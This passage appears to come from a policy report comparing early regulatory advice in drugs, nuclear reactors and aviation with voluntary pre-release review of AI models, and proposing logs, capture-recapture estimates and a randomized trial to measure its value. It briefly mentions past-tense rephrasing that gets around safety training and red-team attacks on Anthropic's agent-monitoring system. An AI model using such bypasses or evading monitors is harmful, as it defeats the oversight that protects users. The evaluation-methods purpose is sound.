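Meetings at the end of phase 2 seemed to help considerably, while meetings shortly before submission helped less. The later meetings usually dealt with the format of the application rather than the trial results. Reviewers sometimes did not identify or record a serious fault until the formal review, although the relevant information may already have been available at the meeting. When they did raise a problem, the company rarely postponed its submission and often had too little time to fix it. Booz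 Allen Hamilton suggested that some companies did not want to follow FDA's advice, and that others may not have understood how serious FDA thought the problem was.

Under the second explanation, reviewers can easily prevent misunderstandings by saying what they expect to happen if the developer makes no change. A reviewer who writes "consider a longer trial" may mean that approval is unlikely without one, but a company under pressure will read it as optional. Apollo Research had the opposite problem with Claude Opus 4, when some readers took its "soft recommendation" for a firm one.

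Booz Allen Hamilton had too few applications for statistical tests and did not collect the companies' own accounts. FDA reviewers gave more attention to new drugs for diseases with few treatments, while companies with drugs for diseases well served by existing treatments sometimes skipped meetings. Some of the apparent benefit of meetings may therefore come from the priority that reviewers and companies gave the drug. The firm also found companies that had solved a problem differently from how FDA recommended, so a company can reject a remedy and still respond properly to a finding.

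Early meetings may also shorten development. Anne Pariser, an FDA official who worked on rare diseases, reported that drugs approved between 2010 and 2012 spent on average over three years less in clinical development if the company had met the FDA before the first human trials. For rare-disease drugs, the difference was six years. These simple averages include only drugs that won approval, so they leave out any that failed after a meeting. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of meetings if they became more common over time, because a drug approved in 2011 after 15 years of trials would have started when fewer companies held such meetings.

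### Canada's review of reactor designs

The closest parallel to voluntary AI review is the optional vendor design review that the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses reactors in Canada, offers to reactor designers. The review is separate from any application to build the reactor. Commission staff first check whether the designer understands Canadian requirements and intends to meet them. They then look for fundamental barriers to licensing, meaning faults serious enough to keep the design from getting a licence. In an optional third phase, the designer can return with more work on particular findings.

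The designer pays for the review, and the commission publishes a summary of the conclusions. The review does not certify the design, and its conclusions do not bind the commission when it later considers a licence application. An AI developer gets a similar review when CAISI or UK AISI tests its model.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed the design of the BWRX-300, a small reactor, separately from deciding whether to license its construction. In March 2023 its staff reported that they had found no fundamental barriers to licensing the design, although some matters needed more work. Ontario Power Generation had applied in October 2022 for a licence to build the reactor at its Darlington site, but the favourable review did not settle that application. The commission held public hearings and granted the licence in April 2025. If the designer had left a serious finding from the first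 review unanswered, the commission could still have refused the licence or imposed conditions, whereas a voluntary AI review has no such second stage.

### Oklo and NuScale

Two American companies had years of early contact with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, and got very different results.

Oklo began discussing its small Aurora reactor with the NRC in 2016 and applied for a licence in March 2020. The NRC refused the application in January 2022. It said Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents or which parts of the reactor were important for safety, even after repeated requests. The NRC did not rule that the design was unsafe, and Oklo was free to apply again.

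After more than five years of contact, Oklo and the NRC evidently still did not share an understanding of what a complete application had to contain. The number of meetings would have been a misleading measure of Oklo's progress. A list of the questions the NRC considered open, with a date and an owner for each, would have been better.

Because a reactor needs approval, missing evidence stops it by default. After the refusal, Oklo could not build its reactor until it answered the NRC's questions. Under a voluntary arrangement, missing evidence stops the release of an AI model only if the developer chooses to wait. Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo Research had too little time to assess it.

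NuScale started talking to the NRC in 2008 and submitted its small reactor design for certification at the end of 2016. The NRC certified it in January 2023 but left three matters open: the radiation shielding in part of the plant, possible leaks from a system that monitors gases around the reactor, and whether unstable water flow could damage the steam generators. Any company that wanted to build the plant would have to resolve them in its own licence application.

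Certification with open issues worked because another decision was required before construction. The NRC could settle most of the design and acknowledge what remained open. An AI developer can also list open problems in a system card, but after release the public is using the model, and nothing automatically requires the developer to return to the reviewer. The developer could create a similar second stage by releasing the model without a risky feature and adding that feature only after a retest supports its launch.

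NuScale later raised the output of each reactor module from 50 to 77 megawatts. The earlier work remained useful, but neither NuScale nor the NRC treated the old certification as covering the new design, and the NRC reviewed that design before approving it in May 2025.

### The change to the Boeing 737 MAX

With the 737 MAX, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was left relying on an outdated description of the aircraft's software. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. At first it was meant to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and Boeing explained this version to the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn about the aircraft.

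In 2016 Boeing extended the MCAS software to low-speed flight, including conditions that can occur soon after take-off, and let it move the tail much further. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the company accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about the change. The group's report did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals and training material that airlines received. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

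Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, and the crew could not recover. The undisclosed change contributed to the crashes, as did Boeing's decision to let the software act on a single sensor. The pilots in the October 2018 crash had never heard of MCAS, so they had less chance of recognising what was happening.

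Other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials assessing the aircraft's airworthiness about the wider role of MCAS, but the officials deciding on pilot training did not have this information. An AI developer could make the same mistake by telling one reviewer about a changed filter and assuming the others will hear of it. Each reviewer needs to record which version it reviewed and the assumptions behind its conclusion, and one person at the developer needs to send every relevant change to all the reviewers.

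The FAA could refuse approval, but the training group could not question a change it had not been told about. In December 2020, after the crashes, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose this kind of safety-critical information to the FAA. AI reviewers are in an even weaker position when only a voluntary agreement requires developers to report changes.

### What carries over to AI

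The size of the drug results does not carry over to AI. Drug companies have a strong reason to follow EMA's advice because they will later need the same committee's approval. An AI developer that ignores CAISI or METR can still launch, so it has less reason to make an expensive change. Receiving advice had little value on its own, and this finding matters more for AI. A system card that states which recommendations the developer followed is therefore much more informative than one that only names five outside reviewers.

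Drug regulators also have more settled requirements. They may argue with a company about the right comparison treatment, but both sides know what a controlled trial is and why it is convincing. AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure deception or loss of control. This weakens the advice they can give, but early advice can still be useful. EMA considers its advice service particularly useful for innovative medicines that existing guidelines do not cover well.

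The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle. A drug's active ingredient normally stays the same from the pivotal trial to sale, so advice given years earlier still concerns the same substance. An AI model can change until days before its release, and its successor may soon follow. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about three months after GPT-5. A 70-day advice procedure starting on GPT-5's release date would have taken most of that time.

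AI developers could still copy several practices without waiting for an approval law:

- **Agree on the test before seeing the result.** EMA comments on the plan for a study and leaves the results for later. An AI reviewer could do the same with a test for biological misuse, including the score that would require stronger safeguards.
- **Write down what the agreement covers and when it lapses.** FDA presumes that an agreed trial design is sufficient unless the science changes significantly. An agreed test plan for an AI model could carry a similar condition.
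- **Match the procedure to the question.** FDA's separate meetings for narrow questions let a company clear up one point without another full consultation. An AI developer that changes one filter could ask for a similarly small review.
- **Publish whether the developer followed the advice.** For medicines whose assessment report it completed after 1 January 2019, EMA summarises the company's questions, the main advice, and whether the company complied. It does this only after authorisation, to protect research during development.

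Prescrire International's *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018) argued that a public regulator should set standards for trials in detailed public guidelines, not through confidential advice tailored to one company. Private advice can give a company an advantage over rivals who never hear it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator has been too lenient. EMA now answers part of this objection by using the advice it gives as a source when it updates its public guidelines.

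AI reviewers could turn repeated findings into public guidance in the same way, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They would need to include lessons from models that developers never released. EMA's routine summaries appear only for authorised medicines, so anyone who reads only those sees how advice worked for successful products and misses many of the failures.

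## How to tell whether early dialogue prevented a failure

Researchers can compare drug companies that followed the advice they received with those that did not. No one seems to have made even this imperfect comparison for AI. Searches of preprints posted since mid-2025 found no study comparing AI releases with and without early outside review, though one may exist elsewhere.

### The missing comparison

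A prevented failure leaves no event to count. Suppose reviewers report a jailbreak in June, engineers fix it in July, and nothing goes wrong after the release in August. The report may have prevented a serious misuse, but the developer's own staff might have found the same jailbreak by August, or no attacker might ever have tried it. An observer would have to know what would have happened without the reviewers, which can't be observed because each release happens only once.

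A developer can reduce the uncertainty with little effort by listing the problems it already knows about before it opens the reviewers' report. Any finding missing from that list was new to the company at the time. For Claude Opus 4, such a list would have shown how much of Apollo Research's report Anthropic already knew, but not what Anthropic's staff would have found later.

Simulation offers another partial answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on a representative sample of real conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. A developer could run this test on the model before and after a fix, using the unfixed version to estimate what would have happened if it had been released. If a fault appeared in 40 of 100,000 conversations before the fix and in two afterwards, the difference would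 be a rough estimate of what the fix prevented. The method suits faults that ordinary users run into, such as flattery, but the sample may not include rare, deliberate attacks.

Comparing many releases is also difficult, because developers choose which models outsiders see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes company policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI for independent evaluation "when available and feasible". A careful company may invite more outsiders and also test its models more thoroughly itself, which would make dialogue look more effective than it is.

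Review can also look less effective than it is if the riskiest models get the most review. Suppose review halves the rate of late failures, and that without it, risky models fail 40% of the time and simple models 10%. If developers send only the risky models to reviewers, 20% of the reviewed models will fail, compared with 10% of the others. An observer who ignored the difference in risk would conclude that review doubles the failure rate.

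Selective publication makes the record even harder to interpret. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) finds that even widely used system cards differ in the evaluations they report. A company that publishes twelve findings may therefore be more candid than one that publishes none, and at least as safe.

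### Five measures and what they hide

Developers could keep the following figures for every release, and observers could ask for them.

| Measure | How to count it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found before and after release | Log each problem with its date, its severity and who found it | Effort, because people who search harder find more |
| Escaped problems | Run the test for each problem found after release on the saved versions that reviewers had | Problems that nobody has found yet |
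| Days from report to fix | Count from the reviewer's report until users have the fix, and give the longest delay as well as the median | Weak patches, and the time a flaw existed before anyone reported it |
| Share of fixes retested | Divide the serious fixes that an outsider retested before release by all serious fixes | How hard the retester tried, and any problems the developer accepted without fixing |
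| Findings that changed a release decision | List each delay, restriction or withheld feature with the finding that led to it | Problems that engineers fixed too early to affect the decision |

The count of escaped problems comes closest to measuring whether early dialogue prevents failures, because it covers failures that reviewers had a chance to prevent. To make this count, the developer has to keep the versions that reviewers used, along with their filters and settings. With those versions, OpenAI or CAISI could check whether the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent already existed when CAISI had early access.

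Whoever keeps the log also needs a rule for deciding when two problems are the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that rephrasing a harmful request, for example in the past tense, can get around a model's safety training. If reviewers report one wording and a user discovers another after launch, the person keeping the log could record the second as either a new problem or a failed fix. A sensible rule would group problems by cause. The developer should set the rule before testing, because otherwise it could later improve its figures by counting early findings separately and combining late ones.

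The number of problems found after release is especially easy to misread. Anthropic says its public bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, generate many reports. If a developer closed such a programme, it would probably learn of fewer problems after release, even though its products had not become safer.

All five measures can also miss a benefit that comes before the review starts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer expecting independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. The reviewers would then find little, and a useful review would look useless in the log.

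### Estimating the problems nobody found

A log lists only known problems, but comparing the problems found by two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many remain. The method comes from biology, where it is called capture-recapture. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second group and count how many are marked. If most are, the researchers probably caught most of the population the first time. The method was introduced to software inspection, in which people read a document or program to find faults, in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

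As an invented example, suppose two teams test the same version of a model. Team A finds 12 problems and Team B finds 10, and 6 problems are on both lists. Team B has found half of Team A's problems. If it is equally good at finding the problems that Team A missed, then its 10 findings are about half of all the problems:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20 problems in total

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so about 4 remain unknown. If both teams had found 8 of the same problems instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. They would have found 14 problems, leaving about 1 unknown.

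This calculation relies on four assumptions:

- Both teams test the same version, and nobody fixes anything between the two tests.
- A team has the same chance of finding each problem.
- A problem that one team finds is no more likely, and no less likely, to be found by the other.
- The teams can tell when they have found the same problem.

The third assumption fails when both teams work from the same documents. Suppose the developer gives both teams the same description of its filters, and both concentrate on the weaknesses it suggests. Their findings will overlap more, but the description won't help them find problems in the parts of the product it leaves out. They may get exactly the results above and estimate 20 problems in total. But if those parts contain 16 more problems, the true total is 36, and 20 problems remain unknown instead of 4.

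Public health researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate how many cases are missing from medical records. In France, the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to other registers, so a case in one source is more likely to be in another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that this makes the estimated total too low, and recommends using at least three sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that researchers cannot directly test whether two sources are independent.

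Some flaws are harder to find than others, which usually makes the estimate too low as well. Both teams will find the obvious jailbreaks, and both may miss one that requires knowledge of an obscure part of the product. If the developer instead assigns hacking to one team and biology to the other, few of their findings will overlap and the estimate will be too high. If none overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

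Chance also affects the estimate when the numbers are this small. If a model had exactly 20 problems and two independent teams found 12 and 10 of them, there would be about a one-in-twelve chance that they shared 8 or more, and the same chance that they shared 4 or fewer. An overlap of 8 would give an estimate of 15 problems in total, with 1 still unfound, while an overlap of 4 would give an estimate of 30, with 12 still unfound.

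Software researchers have tested the method on documents whose faults they already knew. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues) used inspections by software professionals at NASA. One of the documents described a cash machine and contained 29 faults. The estimates were generally too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the better versions, which allow for some faults being harder to find, had a median error of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) also found that the basic method underestimated the remaining faults.

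A later study, El Emam and Laitenberger's *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999), was more favourable to using only two inspectors. They simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations, varying the difficulty of the faults and the skill of the inspectors, and tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. For example, if inspectors find 20 of 30 faults and the method estimates a total of only 24, a company that requires them to find at least 57% of the faults would correctly pass the document using either total.

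A formula by the statistician Chapman was the best version in the simulations. It corrects for small numbers by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. In the example above, it gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4 problems. El Emam and Laitenberger found that using it led to better decisions than never inspecting again. But they simulated errors in computer code, and nobody has shown that problems in AI models follow the same pattern.

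An AI developer could still use the method as a warning. Little overlap between two teams' findings is a good reason to pay for more testing. If the overlap is large, the developer should first check whether the teams had the same briefing. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the remaining problems are, and even a single one could be the most serious.

Planting known flaws is an alternative that does not require two teams. Briand and colleagues trace it to a 1972 report by Mills, who proposed adding artificial errors to software and counting how many the testers found. An AI developer could train hidden faults into a test version of a model. If reviewers found 6 of 10, their measured success rate for faults of that kind would be 60%. But planted software errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones, so the rate for real problems would probably be lower.

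### How little a clean record proves

If a developer consults reviewers early on ten comparable releases and none has a late failure, the true failure rate could still be about one in four.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm that researchers are looking for. If every release has the same chance *p* of a late failure, independently of the others, the chance that ten releases all avoid one is (1 − *p*)^10. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

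(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 1 − 0.741 ≈ 0.26

If 26% of releases failed, a developer would still see ten clean releases in a row about one time in twenty. By the same one-in-twenty standard, the developer would need 29 clean releases in a row to rule out a failure rate of 10% or higher, and 59 to rule out 5% or higher.

Even these figures overstate the evidence, because one company's releases share training methods, filters and staff, so ten of them are weaker evidence than ten independent cases. A record with no known failures may also mean that nobody looked for them. For medical trials with no recorded harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers searched and how long they followed the patients. The length of follow-up matters for AI models too, since a model that has been public for two weeks has had little time to fail.

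A comparison group of the same size would not provide much evidence either. If none of the ten releases with early dialogue failed and three of ten without it did, the result would be encouraging, but few statisticians would call it proof. Even if dialogue made no difference and the three failures were distributed at random among the 20 releases, all three would be in the group without dialogue about one time in ten.

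### How strong the evidence is so far

There is good evidence that dialogue finds real problems. Testers have produced working attacks, and developers, who have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, have confirmed them. In an early embedded assessment in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues report. All of this evidence comes from individual cases, mostly described by the people involved. Nobody has published how many reviews found nothing, or what share of the findings the developers already knew about.

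There is also reasonable evidence that developers fix at least some of the problems reviewers report, though most of it comes from the developers themselves, and outsiders have rarely retested the fixes. It is hard to tell how much one reviewer contributed to an improvement. For example, OpenAI says its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, in addition to its work with UK AISI. UK AISI's attacks clearly led to particular changes, but some of the overall improvement may have come from the other testers.

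There is much less evidence that starting earlier is better. It consists mainly of expert judgement and release schedules, such as the six days OpenAI had between METR's preliminary results and the launch of GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues argued in January 2026 for longer evaluations, but their argument concerns how long access lasts, not when it starts. A team could start three months before launch and have only three days with the model. To isolate the effect of starting early, someone would have to give similar teams the same number of hours with the model at different stages.

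Early reviewers may also seem to prevent more failures than they do, because later training would have removed some of the problems they report. A developer could check this by repeating the reviewers' tests on the next checkpoint before making a specific fix, if waiting is safe.

There is no direct evidence for or against the claim that early dialogue makes late failures rarer. Nobody has published separate failure rates for releases with and without it. Comparing one year with the next would be misleading, because the models and their uses change too. For example, the serious incidents of summer 2026 happened while outside review was expanding, but developers were also giving more capable models more freedom inside their companies.

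### A feasible test

The fairest comparison would let chance decide when reviewers start. Several developers could enter their next major releases in a trial, and an outside body could run it as follows:

1. Before the trial, the developers and reviewers agree on what counts as a serious problem and when two problems are the same.
2. For each release, the outside body draws lots to decide whether the review starts twelve weeks or four weeks before the planned launch. The reviewers get the same total hours in both groups, and some of those hours are for the launch candidate.
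3. The developer gives the outside body a list of the problems it already knows about. Reviewers then send each finding to the developer and the outside body at the same time, so the developer cannot decide which findings enter the record.
4. The outside body records each fix, each problem the developer accepts and each retest.
5. For six months after launch, a separate team spends a fixed number of hours looking for more problems. The outside body checks which of them already existed in the versions that reviewers had.

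Every model would get an outside review, so the trial would not require anyone to release an untested product. A developer with particular reason to fear a model could withdraw it from the lottery and start its review at once. The outside body would report these models separately, because including them in the early group would make that group look riskier.

The trial should not rely on whether each release has a late failure, because it could take too long to show a difference. If late failures occurred in 30% of releases when dialogue started late and 15% when it started early, the trial would need about 120 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 suitable releases a year, that would take twelve years. A smaller trial could compare how many serious problems were still open a week before launch, how many made it into the release, and how much time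 was left for repairs. These results would arrive sooner, but they would show less directly whether the public was safer.

A developer that dislikes lotteries might accept a staggered version. All the companies would begin with late reviews, and each would switch permanently to early ones at a release chosen by lot. Every company would eventually get early reviews, and researchers could compare its releases before and after the switch. Since models and tests improve over time, they would also have to compare companies that had switched with those still waiting in the same months.

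Releases that a developer delays or cancels must stay in the group the lottery assigned them to. Otherwise, if early reviewers found a danger so serious that the developer abandoned the model, the results would omit their greatest success.

Lessons will also spread between the two groups. A company that learns about a weak filter from an early review will not rebuild the same filter for its next model, even if that model is assigned to late review. This helps users but makes the measured benefit of early review smaller than the real one.

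The hardest part may be getting developers to agree to the log. Contracts that require a company's permission to disclose findings would need an exception. The details of attacks could stay secret, with only counts, dates and outcomes published. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and it could run the log. CAISI and UK AISI also have the expertise to run it, but they would be recording their own performance.

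Part of the record could be kept without a trial. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt, a plan for adopting them, and regular progress reports. If both sides also recorded the date of each finding and the version it came from, later researchers could at least compare early findings with late ones.
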